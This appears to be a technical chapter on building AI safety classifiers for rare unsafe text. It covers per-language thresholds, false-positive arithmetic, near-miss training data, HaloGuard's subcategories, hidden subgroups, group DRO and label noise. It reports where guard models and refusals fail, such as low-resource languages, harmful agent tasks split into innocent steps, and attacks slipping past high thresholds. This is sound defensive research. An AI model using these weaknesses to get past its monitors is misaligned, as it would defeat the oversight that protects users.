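Comparing languages is a direct way to test whether subgroups should share a detector, with only its threshold adjusted for each. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) studied three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters in 23 languages. On average, the models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in ten languages that are common on the web, such as English and Chinese, but only 43.9% in six that are rare there, including Swahili and Khmer.

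The team wanted to know whether the models failed to detect harm in the rare languages or detected it and answered anyway. They computed a harm direction by subtracting a model's average activations on harmless prompts from its average activations on harmful ones. This gives a very simple probe, which scores a prompt by how far its activations lie along that direction.

A direction learned from the ten common languages also ranked prompts well in the other 13, with an AUROC above 0.85 in most languages. But harmful prompts in the rare languages had lower scores, so a threshold set on the common languages missed many of them. The languages differed mainly by a shift in the scores, which a separate threshold can correct.

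Aziz and colleagues then compared using the same few local examples only to set a threshold for the language, keeping the shared direction, with using them to learn a new direction for the language. With the shared direction, one or two harmful and one or two harmless examples were often enough to improve F1. New directions improved as the number of examples grew, but with few examples they were usually worse. The pooling calculation predicts this, because learning a direction requires estimating thousands of numbers from the examples, while setting a threshold requires estimating one.

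The team also built a shared classifier that uses ten directions instead of one, and used it to control refusals. When the classifier labeled a prompt harmful, the system shifted the model's activations along the harm direction, which makes refusal more likely. When it labeled a prompt harmless, the system removed that direction from the activations. The table gives the percentage of harmful prompts refused minus the percentage of harmless prompts refused, averaged over the six rare languages.

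| Model | No intervention | Shared classifier, no local examples | Shared classifier, 32 local examples per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 15.3 | 38.6 | 42.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 60.1 | 75.6 | 79.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 26.6 | 19.0 | 41.5 |

For Qwen and Gemma, most of the gain came without any local examples, but for Llama, the shared classifier made results worse until it had some. Another of the team's tests suggests why. They added examples from one rare language to the classifier's training data, then tested it on that language and on the others. With Gemma, the average F1 was 0.91 in both cases, but with Llama it was 0.80 on the same language and 0.63 on different ones. In the pooling formula, τ² is small for Gemma and large for Llama, so how much to split by language depends on the model that the probe reads.

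The study chose thresholds to maximise F1 on equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples. A safety classifier on real traffic needs a much lower false-positive rate. 32 benign examples are too few to set a threshold for that, because even one false alarm among them is a rate of 3%. An operator would need thousands of benign texts in each language, though these are far easier to collect than unsafe ones.

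### How false positives add up across detectors

Suppose an operator flags an item if any of 20 category detectors fires, and each detector flags 0.1% of benign items. If no two detectors flag the same benign item, together they flag 20 × 0.1% = 2% of benign items. If their mistakes are independent, the total is 1 − 0.999²⁰, or 1.98%. The total stays at 0.1% only if all 20 detectors flag the same benign items. Shared mistakes therefore reduce false alarms here, whereas they increase them in a cascade.

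In the running example, a combined false-positive rate of 2% would produce about 200,000 false alarms a day. With 90% recall, precision would be 0.45%, compared with 8.3% for a single detector with a false-positive rate of 0.1%. To keep the combined rate at 0.1%, each of the 20 detectors would need a rate of about 0.005%, or one false alarm per 20,000 benign items.

An operator can set a different false-alarm rate for each detector, allowing more false alarms in categories where a miss does more harm. The combined system also catches some unsafe items through the wrong detector, for example when a fraud detector flags a request for malware, so measuring each detector only on its own category underestimates the system's recall.

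In the seven-category classifiers, false positives add up across categories on a small scale. Da Cruz Filho and colleagues counted a prompt as blocked if any category scored at least 0.5. DistilBERT blocked 62 of 600 harmless prompts (10.3%), so its false-positive rate per category must have averaged at least about 1.5%. Many of the 600 prompts were deliberately written to resemble harmful ones, so the rate on everyday text would probably be lower.

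The team's software supported a separate threshold for each category, but the team left them all at 0.5. Their development data contained no harmless prompts, so tuning on it would have lowered the thresholds without counting the extra false alarms.

The fixed threshold also affects the team's main finding about training, that weighting the categories was the only decisive part of their method. They weighted each category's positive examples by the square root of the ratio of negatives to positives, capped at 12. Without the weights, a small neural network's average F1 over the seven categories fell from 0.42 to 0.25, and its F1 for self-harm fell from 0.57 to 0.20. Its false-positive rate on harmless prompts also fell, from 16.7% to 9.0%, as it would if removing the weights had lowered all the scores.

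The weight for self-harm was roughly 8, which in theory is equivalent to lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.11. Separate thresholds might therefore have recovered much of the loss without weights, but the team did not test this.

### Everyday text and near-misses

The average false-positive rate can hide a much higher rate on benign text that resembles harmful text. Sharma, Tong and colleagues measured how often the January 2025 chemical weapons classifiers blocked several kinds of benign text, including exam questions from MMLU and harder, expert-written science questions from GPQA.

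| Benign text | Share blocked by the classifiers |
|---|---|
| 5,000 random conversations on Claude.ai | 0.38% |
| 1,000 users' conversations about chemistry | 3.4% |
| Chemistry questions from MMLU | 1.50% |
| Chemistry questions from GPQA | 26.05% |

The figures for conversations exclude those the model would have refused anyway. If one exchange in 1,000 resembled a GPQA chemistry question, blocking 26% of such exchanges would raise the overall false-positive rate by 0.026 percentage points. The operator would barely notice this increase, even though a research chemist would have about a quarter of their questions blocked. Anthropic's 2026 cascade flags much less traffic overall, but that alone doesn't establish that its false-positive rate on expert chemistry is low.

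Among classifiers equally resistant to attacks, larger ones generally had lower false-positive rates on both sets of exam questions. Some of the false alarms therefore occurred because small classifiers were not good enough at difficult chemistry.

The team also tested varied benign training data, which a language model wrote from a list of topics in three groups: harmless chemistry, harmful requests unrelated to chemistry, and harmless requests about other things. Adding this data to a general pool of benign text raised the classifiers' robustness to attacks by more than 40%.

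Benign examples help a classifier catch attacks because the team set the thresholds to keep false positives below fixed limits. If benign near-misses score high, the threshold has to be high too, and attacks with middling scores get through. Once the classifier learns to give near-misses low scores, the operator can lower the threshold and catch more attacks at the same false-positive rate.

Leaving any one of the three groups out of the training data also made the classifiers worse, especially the one that classifies the model's answers. However, these experiments test what the benign data should cover, not whether a classifier should have separate outputs or models for different kinds of benign text.

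Near-misses can also be too close to the harmful categories. The team left out data from automated attacks because its supposedly benign examples were so similar to harmful ones that they made the labels noisier.

### Clustering the benign class

A builder can also divide the benign class without choosing its types in advance. *Local decomposition for rare class analysis* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2007) clusters the examples within each large class into subclasses of roughly balanced size, then trains an ordinary classifier to tell all the resulting classes apart. Unlike undersampling, this method keeps every benign example. *COG* (Wu, Xiong and Chen, 2010) is a journal article on the same method.

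Splitting benign text into subgroups can help a linear classifier when that text lies on several sides of the unsafe text. For example, if the unsafe examples form a cluster inside a ring of benign ones, no single straight line separates the two classes. If the builder cuts the ring into four arcs, a line can separate the unsafe cluster from each arc, and the four lines together enclose the cluster. Splitting probably helps linear probes more than guard models, which can already learn curved boundaries.

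Clustering can also lower the effective threshold for labeling text unsafe without the builder noticing. Suppose a text has a 10% chance of being unsafe, and the remaining 90% is spread evenly over ten benign subclasses. Each subclass has a probability of 9%, so a classifier that picks the most probable class will label the text unsafe. Adding up the benign probabilities before deciding avoids this. Researchers who skip this step in a comparison may credit clustering with a gain in recall that a lower threshold would also have produced.

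### Balancing every group separately

Some builders balance the classes within each group, so that no language or product has mostly unsafe or mostly benign training data. This stops the model from treating the group itself as a sign of harm. It also removes real differences between the groups' base rates from the training data.

Suppose a company offers a consumer chatbot, where one exchange in 1,000 is unsafe, and a coding tool, where one in 100,000 is. The two products have equal traffic, and the classifier's builder balances the training data for each to 50% unsafe. A text that scores 0.99 is then more likely to be unsafe if it came from the chatbot than if it came from the coding tool.

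| | Consumer chatbot | Coding tool |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Score after balanced training | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Probability with the product's own prior correction | 9.0% | 0.10% |
| Probability with one correction for both products | 4.8% | 4.8% |

A single correction based on the average base rate makes the coding tool's text look nearly 50 times as likely to be unsafe as it is. Each group therefore needs its own prior correction, calculated from its own base rate and training share.

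Separate corrections change how items from different groups rank against each other, which matters if reviewers work through a single queue. But they require an estimate of every group's base rate. A random sample of 100,000 exchanges from the coding tool would contain about one unsafe exchange, so the estimate of its base rate would be very rough. Checking each group's calibration is difficult for the same reason.

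Hosseininasab and Shugan (2026), in *Learning Under Localized Minority Imbalance*, analyse a more general problem, in which the training data lacks rare-class examples in some regions more than in others. For an item with features *x*:

log-odds in the training data = true log-odds + log(share of rare items kept at *x* / share of common items kept at *x*)

Prior correction removes the last term if it is constant, but a term that varies with *x* changes the ranking. Balancing by group is an easy case because the term has one known value in each group. The problem is harder when nobody knows why some region of the data has few unsafe examples. For example, a training set might contain little unsafe Khmer text because Khmer speakers rarely ask for harmful help, or because nobody on the labelling team reads Khmer. Hosseininasab and Shugan prove that one can't distinguish such explanations using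 the training data alone. A safety team would need outside evidence, such as a review of randomly chosen Khmer traffic.

They also prove that dividing the data can help even if the division is imperfect. If the distortion within a region stays within δ of a constant, the ideal classifier still correctly ranks any two items in that region whose true log-odds differ by more than 2δ.

Their method uses a decision tree to look for regions with a similar distortion, then trains one classifier per region and averages all the classifiers. Smaller regions contain less data, which increases variance, so they split only the common class. Each classifier trains on the common examples from its own region and the rare examples from every region.

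Hosseininasab and Shugan tested the method on eight tabular datasets after deleting 95% of the rare examples, mostly from particular regions. The method had the best average F1 on test data without deletions. When they deleted rare examples at random instead, existing methods did best, so the cause of the imbalance matters as well as its size. Test sets drawn from the data with deletions were misleading because they favoured models that had learned where rare examples were missing.

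The results come from simulated damage to tables of numbers, and the method could fail on text. If the regions were languages, the Swahili classifier would be trained on benign text only in Swahili but on unsafe text in every language. It could learn to treat any other language as a sign of harm, and its vote would then raise the scores of benign text in those languages. A very similar problem occurred during the development of HaloGuard.

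### HaloGuard's 2,940 subcategories

*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) takes splitting further than the other classifiers described here. Astroware released HaloGuard, a guard model for prompts, in July 2026 in versions with 0.8 and 4 billion parameters. Its developers wrote 46 policies and divided them into 2,940 subcategories. Of these, 524 fall under 17 policies for benign everyday text, and the other 2,416 fall under 29 policies that each cover a harm and its near-misses.

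A language model generated training prompts for each subcategory. For each harmful subcategory, the developers also defined a benign counterpart with the same topic and much of the same vocabulary but a legitimate purpose. The counterpart of a request about using accelerants for arson might be a question about detecting accelerants after a fire. Words such as "accelerant" then appear in both classes, so the classifier can't rely on them. The dataset has about 1.26 million prompts, of which 35% are harmful, 48% are near-misses and 17% are everyday text.

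HaloGuard uses its 2,940 subcategories only to organise the data. It is a single model that generates one or more of 75 broader labels, each with its own threshold, and the system reduces the result to safe or unsafe. A separate model for each subcategory would have had very little data, about 430 prompts on average, many of them translations or reworded copies.

The 0.8-billion-parameter version had an average F1 of 90.9 on seven public test sets, compared with 87.0 for the best of the other guard models. Its false-positive rate was 4.3%. However, the developers did not isolate the effect of splitting. They did not train a version with fewer subcategories or without the paired benign prompts, and they did not compare the 75 thresholds with a single one. The gain could also have come from the amount of training data or a newer base model.

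Similarity between the training and test data is another possible explanation. The developers used the training portions of several public datasets as models of style and extra examples. HaloGuard's largest gains over the best competing score were on two of those datasets, ToxicChat (7.9 points) and WildGuardTest (7.0 points). On the three test sets whose training data it did not use, it led by 2.7 points on one, tied on another and trailed by 1.3 on the third. The similarity may not fully explain the gains, since the WildGuard model also trained on WildGuard's data and scored 7.0 points lower than HaloGuard on that test.

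In an early version, the developers translated only the harmful prompts into other languages, which left the classes unbalanced within those languages. The model learned to treat non-Latin script as a sign of harm and rated the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" as almost certainly unsafe. The developers then translated both halves of each pair, which reduced the problem but did not remove it. This table gives the smaller model's results on a multilingual test and the harmful share of its training data in each group of languages.

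| Languages | False-positive rate | Harmful prompts missed | Harmful share of training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 22.1% | 0.3% | 45.4% |
| European languages and Hebrew | 16.2% | 1.0% | 26.7% |
| Chinese, Japanese and Korean | 22.5% | 1.4% | 25.4% |
| Arabic, Persian and Urdu | 22.9% | 2.0% | 27.7% |
| Indic languages | 68.5% | 5.8% | 28.7% |
| Southeast Asian languages | 62.7% | 8.7% | 30.1% |

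*HaloGuard 1.0* attributes the very high false-positive rates in the last two rows partly to a small harmful share in the training data. The table doesn't support this, because the groups in the three rows above have even smaller harmful shares and far fewer false positives. A smaller harmful share should also reduce false positives by lowering the classifier's scores. Poor translations or too little variety in the benign examples are more plausible causes, but the developers did not test either.

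Separate thresholds for each language would help only partly. In the Indic and Southeast Asian languages, the model wrongly flags more benign prompts than in English and misses more harmful ones. Raising the threshold would reduce the false alarms but increase the misses, so no threshold could match the English results. The model is worse at ranking harmful prompts above benign ones in these languages, and improving the ranking would take better training data or a model that handles these languages better. The larger version has the same weakness, with false-positive rates of 60.7% for Indic languages and 52.6% for Southeast Asian ones.

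## Subgroups that nobody has labelled

HaloGuard's developers could see how badly their model did in Indic languages because they knew the language of every test prompt. Examples of a new form of misuse have no label that sets them apart. Suppose 95% of the unsafe examples filed under "fraud" are phishing emails and the other 5% are scripts for phone calls in a cloned voice. A classifier that catches 95% of the emails but only 20% of the scripts has a recall of 91% for fraud, and its builder may never learn that it misses most of the scripts.

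A class can contain subgroups that nobody has labelled, and a good average over the class can hide poor results on one of them. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues called this problem hidden stratification in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019). Guard models have a similar gap for harmful computer tasks split into innocent-looking steps. The best guard in *AgentHazard* (2026) flagged only 27% of such tasks when given all the steps.

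### Chest drains and collapsed lungs

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues examined a network that recognises 14 conditions in chest X-rays. One of them is pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, which doctors often treat by inserting a tube called a chest drain. The network's AUROC for pneumothorax was 0.87. A radiologist who reviewed its mistakes noticed that many of the missed cases had no drain, so the team labelled the pneumothorax cases in the test set by whether a drain was visible. The AUROC was 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one.

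About 80% of the cases had a drain, so the average mostly reflected accuracy on the easy group. But the cases without a drain matter most, because an untreated pneumothorax can be fatal. The drains also help explain a known gap in accuracy between male and female patients. In *Slicing Through Bias* (2024), this gap was no longer significant once the researchers balanced the data for chest drains.

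Oakden-Rayner and colleagues describe three ways to look for hidden subgroups: listing them in advance and labelling the test data, reading the classifier's errors, and clustering. *HaloGuard 1.0* takes the first approach with its 2,940 subcategories, but a list omits any kind of misuse its writers haven't thought of.

Reading through the classifier's errors works well for false alarms, which reviewers see anyway. Missed unsafe items are much harder to find. In the running example, the classifier misses 100 unsafe exchanges a day among the 9.9 million it passes, or about one in 99,000.

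### Small clusters can matter more than the class ratio

Earlier researchers met a related problem in rule-based classifiers, where they called a rule that covers only a few training examples a small disjunct. Weiss, in *The Impact of Small Disjuncts on Classifier Learning*, analysed 30 datasets and attributed many, if not most, errors to such rules. Jo and Japkowicz (2004), in *Class imbalances versus small disjuncts*, argued that the difficulty often comes from the small, scattered clusters that tend to make up a rare class, rather than from the class ratio. Dealing with those clusters can help more than equalising the classes.

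One builder might have 1,000 unsafe texts about a single scam, and another might have ten texts about each of 100 scams. Both can have the same training share ρ, but the second has a much harder problem. Aguiar, Krawczyk and Cano (2022) note in *A survey on learning from imbalanced data streams* that even a very high class ratio does little harm if the classes are well separated and both have enough examples.

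### GEORGE: finding subgroups by clustering

Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues (2022), in *No Subclass Left Behind*, present GEORGE, a method that looks for hidden subgroups and then trains a classifier to do better on them:

1. Train an ordinary classifier using only the class labels, such as "unsafe" and "benign".
2. Record the activations in the network's last hidden layer for every training example, compress them to fewer dimensions, and cluster each class separately. GEORGE chooses the number of clusters automatically and splits them further to find small ones.
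3. Train a new classifier to minimise the average loss of whichever cluster has the highest average loss.

If cluster *c* has *n*_c examples, the objective in the last step is:

minimise, over classifiers, the maximum over *c* of [(1/*n*_c) × total loss on the examples in *c*]

The team tested GEORGE on four image datasets. Averaged over the four, the error on the worst subgroup fell by 22%, compared with 51% when the last step used the true subgroup labels. (The paper also reports a gain of up to 22 percentage points in accuracy, but that is the best result on one dataset.) The average covers very different outcomes, as these three datasets show:

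| Task | Measure on the worst or hardest subgroup | Standard training | GEORGE | True subgroup labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blond or not, in celebrity photographs | Accuracy | 40.3% | 53.7% | 89.3% |
| Digits below 5 or not, with most 8s removed | Accuracy | 93.9% | 95.7% | 96.8% |
| Malignant or benign skin lesions | AUROC on lesions that needed a biopsy | 0.875 | 0.876 | 0.875 |

On the celebrity photographs, standard training did badly on blond men, who make up 6% of the blond class. GEORGE found a cluster that contained about 88% of the blond men, but they were only about 14% of its members. Clustering features from a large pretrained image network instead raised that share to 93% and worst-group accuracy to 87.3%. On the other datasets, the pretrained features did worse than the classifier's own, so a builder can't know in advance which features to cluster.

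### Neglected subgroups and inherently hard ones

Sohoni and colleagues distinguish two causes of poor results on a subgroup. The classifier may do poorly because the subgroup is rare, which the builder can fix by giving its examples extra weight if they can be identified. Or the subgroup may resemble the other class so closely that no classifier could do well on it. The skin lesions seem to be the second case, since even using the true subgroup labels brought no improvement.

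Clustering was still useful there because it showed that many benign images contained a brightly coloured patch, which made them easy to classify, and that the lesions needing a biopsy were the hardest. A doctor who set one threshold using the overall results would get lower sensitivity on those lesions than intended.

Clustering can in principle find the subgroups with the worst accuracy gaps. If two subgroups of the same class have the same distribution of features, the classifier must err equally often on both, so a gap in accuracy means that their features differ. But the only difference may be that one subgroup lies slightly closer to the other class, and it may not form a separate cluster. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) adds that networks learn to ignore variation irrelevant to their task, so their internal features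 may not reveal subgroups defined by it.

For safety classifiers, the inherently hard cases include requests that a student and a poisoner would word identically. No clustering or weighting of the text can separate the student's requests from the poisoner's.

### Minimising the loss of the worst group

The last step of GEORGE uses group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, developed a practical algorithm for it, using groups that the builder has already labelled. Each group *g* has a weight *q*_g, which changes during training:

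new *q*_g ∝ old *q*_g × e^(*η* × loss on group *g*)

The algorithm rescales the weights so they add up to 1, then updates the network using the weighted loss. Groups with high losses gain weight, and *η* controls how quickly.

Like class weights, group DRO has little effect on a network that fits every training example, because the loss is then near zero in every group. On the celebrity photographs, standard training and group DRO both had a worst-group accuracy of 41.1% with ordinary settings. With a strong L2 penalty, worst-group accuracy was 86.7% for group DRO and 37.8% for standard training, while average accuracy was 93.5% for group DRO and 95.8% for standard training.

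Small groups are also easier to memorise, so their training loss understates their error on new data. Sagawa and colleagues compensated by adding *C*/√*n*_g to each group's loss, where *n*_g is the size of the group and *C* is a constant the builder tunes. On photographs of water birds and land birds, this raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% but lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%.

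The objective is a poor fit for rare unsafe text because it ignores how common each group is. A classifier that errs on 10% of every group scores better than one that misses 12% of a single unsafe subgroup and makes almost no other errors. In the running example, a 10% error rate on benign exchanges would mean about a million false alarms a day, so an operator would need to limit the false-positive rate separately.

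### Equalising group sizes

A builder who knows the groups can instead make them equally large in training. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) compared this with group DRO on four datasets. One of them, CivilComments, contains online comments labelled as toxic or non-toxic and by the identities they mention, such as Muslim or female. The figures below are averages over five runs.

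| Training on CivilComments | Group labels used in training | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | No | 61.3% |
| Undersample the larger class | No | 51.2% |
| Draw both classes equally often | No | 67.5% |
| Undersample the larger groups | Yes | 71.8% |
| Draw all groups equally often | Yes | 72.0% |
| Group DRO | Yes | 69.9% |

The last three results are too close to rank. Group DRO averaged 80.5% over all four datasets and group undersampling averaged 78.8%. The gap is mainly due to one dataset of sentence pairs, on which group DRO did much better. Group undersampling was about seven times as fast per pass through the data.

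Undersampling by class alone did worse than standard training. Sampling each class equally often gives the same balance but did much better, so the balance can't explain the poor result. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that random undersampling sometimes discards most of a small group that the classifier needed in its training data.

All these figures depend on group labels in the validation data, which the team used to choose settings and decide when to stop training. Choosing by average accuracy instead lowered worst-group accuracy by 10 to 24 percentage points, averaged over the datasets. Training without group labels lowered it much less, since sampling each class equally often scored only 2.6 points below group undersampling. A safety team that can label only part of its data by subgroup should start with the validation set.

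### Why discarding data can help the worst group

*Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (Chaudhuri, Ahuja and colleagues, 2022) explains why undersampling works by looking at extreme examples. It studies linear classifiers that get every training example right and leave the widest possible gap between the classes. With a single input feature, such a classifier puts its boundary halfway between the most unsafe-looking benign example and the most benign-looking unsafe one.

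If each class follows a bell curve, a larger sample contains more extreme values. The most extreme of 10,000 benign examples lies about 3.85 standard deviations from the benign average, while the most extreme of 100 unsafe examples lies about 2.51 from the unsafe average. The boundary is therefore too close to the unsafe class by about (3.85 − 2.51)/2 = 0.67 standard deviations. Keeping only 100 benign examples removes this bias, but the boundary's standard deviation from one sample to the next rises from about 0.26 to 0.30. If values have a hard limit instead of long tails, large samples are hardly more extreme than small ones, and discarding data doesn't help.

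Moving the threshold would also correct this bias, but not the effect of unequal group sizes within each class. Suppose most unsafe training texts are informal and most benign ones are formal. The extreme examples from these two large groups determine the boundary, so the classifier relies partly on formality and makes more errors on formal unsafe texts and informal benign ones. Making all four groups the same size removes this reliance on formality.

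Chaudhuri and colleagues tested the idea by retraining only the last layer of image networks on equal groups:

| Dataset | Worst-group accuracy before | After | Average accuracy before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrity photographs | 36% | 83% | 95% | 91% |
| Water birds and land birds | 63% | 88% | 89% | 93% |

Average accuracy on the bird photographs probably rose because the hard groups are more common in the test set than in training. When Sagawa and colleagues weighted the groups by their share of the training data, group DRO lowered average accuracy on the same photographs from 97.0% to 93.5%.

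The theory applies only when a linear boundary perfectly separates the classes in the training data. When the classes overlap, Wang's result for logistic regression applies instead, and discarding benign examples makes the model less stable. Probes with thousands of input features and few unsafe examples may well separate their training data, so the theory is more relevant to them.

### Recent tests on text classifiers

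Recent tests confirm that text classifiers can fail badly on a subgroup, though most of these tests use subgroups that already have labels. In *Fisher-Glass Learning* (2026), a toxicity classifier misclassified 56% of the non-toxic comments that mention Black people.

*Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) tested guard models on several combinations of harmful and benign prompts, using thresholds that flagged 1% of the benign ones. ShieldGemma caught 80% to 95% of harmful prompts when the benign set consisted of ordinary instructions, but only 15% to 31% when it consisted of benign prompts that resemble harmful ones. WildGuard caught at least 97.5% on every combination, so this weakness isn't inherent to the task.

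Worst-group accuracy can also mislead when researchers compare methods at a single threshold. *UNMASK* (2026) presents a method for finding misleading cues in text classifiers. On CivilComments, its worst-group accuracy was 66.0%, against 69.3% for a simpler word-based method, but the methods' averages over all 16 groups differed by no more than 0.6 points. UNMASK was more accurate than the average of three simpler methods on all eight non-toxic groups and less accurate on all eight toxic ones. A slightly stricter threshold for labelling comments toxic would produce the same pattern, so the lower worst-group score may be weak evidence of how well the classifier ranks comments.

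Evidence is mixed on whether clusters of text correspond to useful subgroups. *A Cascaded Unsupervised-Supervised NLP Pipeline for Detecting Accusatory Language in Public Procurement* (2026) looked for rare accusations in questions about government contracts. Clustering with features from LLaMA scattered the accusations widely, but several settings using RoBERTa, an older language model, put more than half in one cluster. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), clusters didn't match the true labels for sentiment or emotion. Clusters of unsafe text might similarly follow topic or style instead of the type of misuse.

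### When a cluster holds ten unsafe items

If a new kind of misuse makes up 1% of a builder's 1,000 unsafe examples, the builder has only ten examples of it. Sohoni and colleagues found that standard clustering methods often missed small clusters even when they were well separated, so their method, GEORGE, splits its clusters further. Even so, GEORGE isolated the rare digit 8 in only 80% of runs and the lesions needing a biopsy in 70%.

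Ten examples are also too few to estimate recall precisely. If the classifier catches five of them, the 95% interval for its recall runs from 19% to 81%. A builder who looks at many clusters may also find some that look bad by chance. If true recall is 90% everywhere, the chance of catching five or fewer out of ten is only 0.16% for one cluster, but the chance that this happens in at least one of 100 such clusters is 15%.

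Ten examples are also too few for retraining. Cutting each of 20 groups to ten examples would leave a training set of 200. Group DRO would keep all the data but could put most of its weight on ten texts, which a large network can easily memorise. Small clusters are more useful for deciding which examples to read and which kinds to collect more of.

### Checking a discovered subgroup

The usual check is to find subgroups in validation data, fix the rule that assigns items to them, and apply it to separate test data, as in *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025). This catches subgroups that looked bad by chance, but it doesn't show that a subgroup is meaningful. A cluster based on the classifier's own features may collect unsafe texts with low scores, and its recall would then be low in the test data too, even if the texts had nothing else in common. A person still has to read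 the texts and look for a shared theme.

Neher and Wolfson (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance*, offer a method with stronger safeguards. It builds a tree that divides cases by recorded characteristics, such as a patient's age and blood pressure. For text, these might be length, language, topic and product. The method can look for differences in calibration, recall or precision. For recall, it compares two distributions:

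*T* = the largest gap, over all values *z*, between the share of caught unsafe items with a characteristic at or below *z* and the same share among all unsafe items

Suppose 700 of 1,000 unsafe texts are short and 300 are long, and the classifier catches 665 of the short ones and 165 of the long ones. Short texts make up 70% of all unsafe texts but 80% of those caught, a gap of 10 percentage points. To test whether chance could explain such a gap, the method shuffles the outcomes and scores among the items 500 times and recalculates *T* each time. It splits the data only if the real gap is unusually large after allowing for the number of characteristics it tried. It then repeats the process within each part.

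In simulations with 1,000 cases and no real differences in calibration, the tree made a split 4.8% of the time, close to the intended 5%. It split 94% of the time when the differences were large, but rarely identified the characteristics responsible when the differences were small. About 40% of the simulated cases were positive, so a safety team would need roughly 400 unsafe exchanges to match these conditions.

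Neher and Wolfson also applied the method to models that predict deaths among 30,510 heart-attack patients. They found subgroups in 60% of the data, and many of the differences reappeared in a separate 20%. A minimum of 50 patients per subgroup was a reasonable balance between reliable estimates and keeping enough subgroups. A safety team measuring recall would need to apply the minimum to unsafe items instead. With 50 unsafe items and a recall of 90%, the standard error is about 4 percentage points. Neher and Wolfson call the differences exploratory because the error guarantee covers each split but not the finished tree. They haven't tested the method on text.

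Dwivedi, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *Stable discovery of interpretable subgroups via calibration in causal studies*, went further in checking subgroups of patients who responded unusually strongly to a drug. They ranked their models partly by how stable the results were under seven changes to the data. They used the test set only once, at the end, and then looked at the same subgroups in a second clinical trial.

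The equivalent for a safety classifier would be a later month's traffic, but a small subgroup may hardly appear in it. If the subgroup makes up 1% of unsafe exchanges in the running example, a random sample of a million exchanges would contain about one exchange from the subgroup. The team would probably have to write new examples, and those may differ from what real users send.

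## Wrong labels in the rare class

We have assumed so far that every label is right. But a labeller, whether a person or a language model, has a recall and a false-positive rate like any other classifier. When unsafe exchanges are rare, false positives can therefore make up a large share of the exchanges labelled unsafe, just as they can with flags. Suppose a language model labels a full day of the running example's traffic, catching 95% of the unsafe exchanges and wrongly labelling 0.5% of the benign ones as unsafe.

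| | Marked unsafe | Marked benign |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe exchange | 950 | 50 |
| Benign exchange | 49,995 | 9,949,005 |

Only 950 of the 50,945 exchanges marked unsafe, or about 1.9%, are actually unsafe. The nearly 10 million exchanges marked benign include only 50 unsafe ones. For half of the "unsafe" labels to be correct, the labeller could mislabel only about one in 10,500 benign exchanges.

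### Labelling likely candidates twice

A builder can get a much purer set by labelling only the exchanges that an existing classifier flags. In the running example, the classifier flags 100,890 exchanges, of which 900 are unsafe. The flagged benign exchanges tend to resemble unsafe ones, so the labeller will probably make more mistakes on them. The table assumes that it wrongly marks 5% of them as unsafe instead of 0.5%, and that a second labeller with the same error rates checks everything the first one marked unsafe.

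| Procedure | Correct "unsafe" labels | Wrong "unsafe" labels | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label all traffic once | 950 | 49,995 | 1.9% |
| Label only flagged exchanges | 855 | 5,000 | 15% |
| Check those marked unsafe a second time | 812 | 250 | 76% |

The second check adds only about 6,000 labels to the first 101,000. As with a cascade, the 76% figure holds only if the two labellers make mistakes independently.

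The procedure also loses 188 of the 1,000 unsafe exchanges. The labellers miss 88 and never see the other 100, because the old classifier didn't flag them. Those 100 are the examples a new classifier most needs. If the old classifier catches only 20% of voice-cloning scripts, at most 20% can enter the new training set, and a test set built the same way will hide the gap. Prior correction can't repair this bias, because selection depends on the score as well as the class. Labelling a random sample of unflagged traffic would avoid the bias, but only about one in 100,000 unflagged exchanges is unsafe.

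### How rebalancing amplifies wrong labels

If a builder balances the classes using the labels from the single pass over all traffic, each exchange labeled unsafe gets a weight of about 195. Each wrong "unsafe" label then counts as much as about 195 correct benign labels. Benign text makes up 98% of the exchanges labeled unsafe.

Other forms of rebalancing have similar effects:

- Oversampling repeats wrong labels along with right ones. When Mishra and colleagues oversampled to a 20% harmful share, each harmful label appeared about 6.5 times on average, which gives a large network more chances to memorise the mistakes.
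- Undersampling keeps every wrong "unsafe" mark but discards most of the correctly labelled benign text that would have counteracted it.
- Focal loss concentrates on examples the model gets "wrong". With γ = 2, a benign text that scores 0.01 keeps 98% of its loss if the label wrongly says "unsafe", but hardly any if the label is right.

The effect on scores is easy to calculate if the labeller's errors depend only on an item's true class. Let *m* be the share of unsafe items that the labeller misses and *f* the share of benign items that it wrongly marks. A text with a true probability *p* of being unsafe then has this chance of an "unsafe" label:

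chance of an "unsafe" label = (1 − *m*) × *p* + *f* × (1 − *p*)

The table shows the scores an ideal model would give after full balancing, with correct labels and with the labels from the single pass.

| True chance that the text is unsafe | Score with correct labels | Score with noisy labels |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.495 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.990 | 0.741 |
| 1 in 2 | 0.9999 | 0.994 |

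With noisy labels, a certainly benign text scores just below the threshold of 0.5, so a small error in the model's fit could make the classifier flag much of ordinary traffic. Prior correction that ignores the noise would turn a true chance of one in 100 into about one in 3,500.

### When noise leaves the best classifier unchanged

The noisy scores are distorted, but they are still in the right order and cross 0.5 at the same point as the clean ones. Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues (2015), in *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation*, proved that this holds in general when errors depend only on the true class. Let α be the benign share of the set marked unsafe, and β the unsafe share of the set marked benign. Then, for any classifier:

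balanced error on noisy labels = (1 − α − β) × true balanced error + (α + β) / 2

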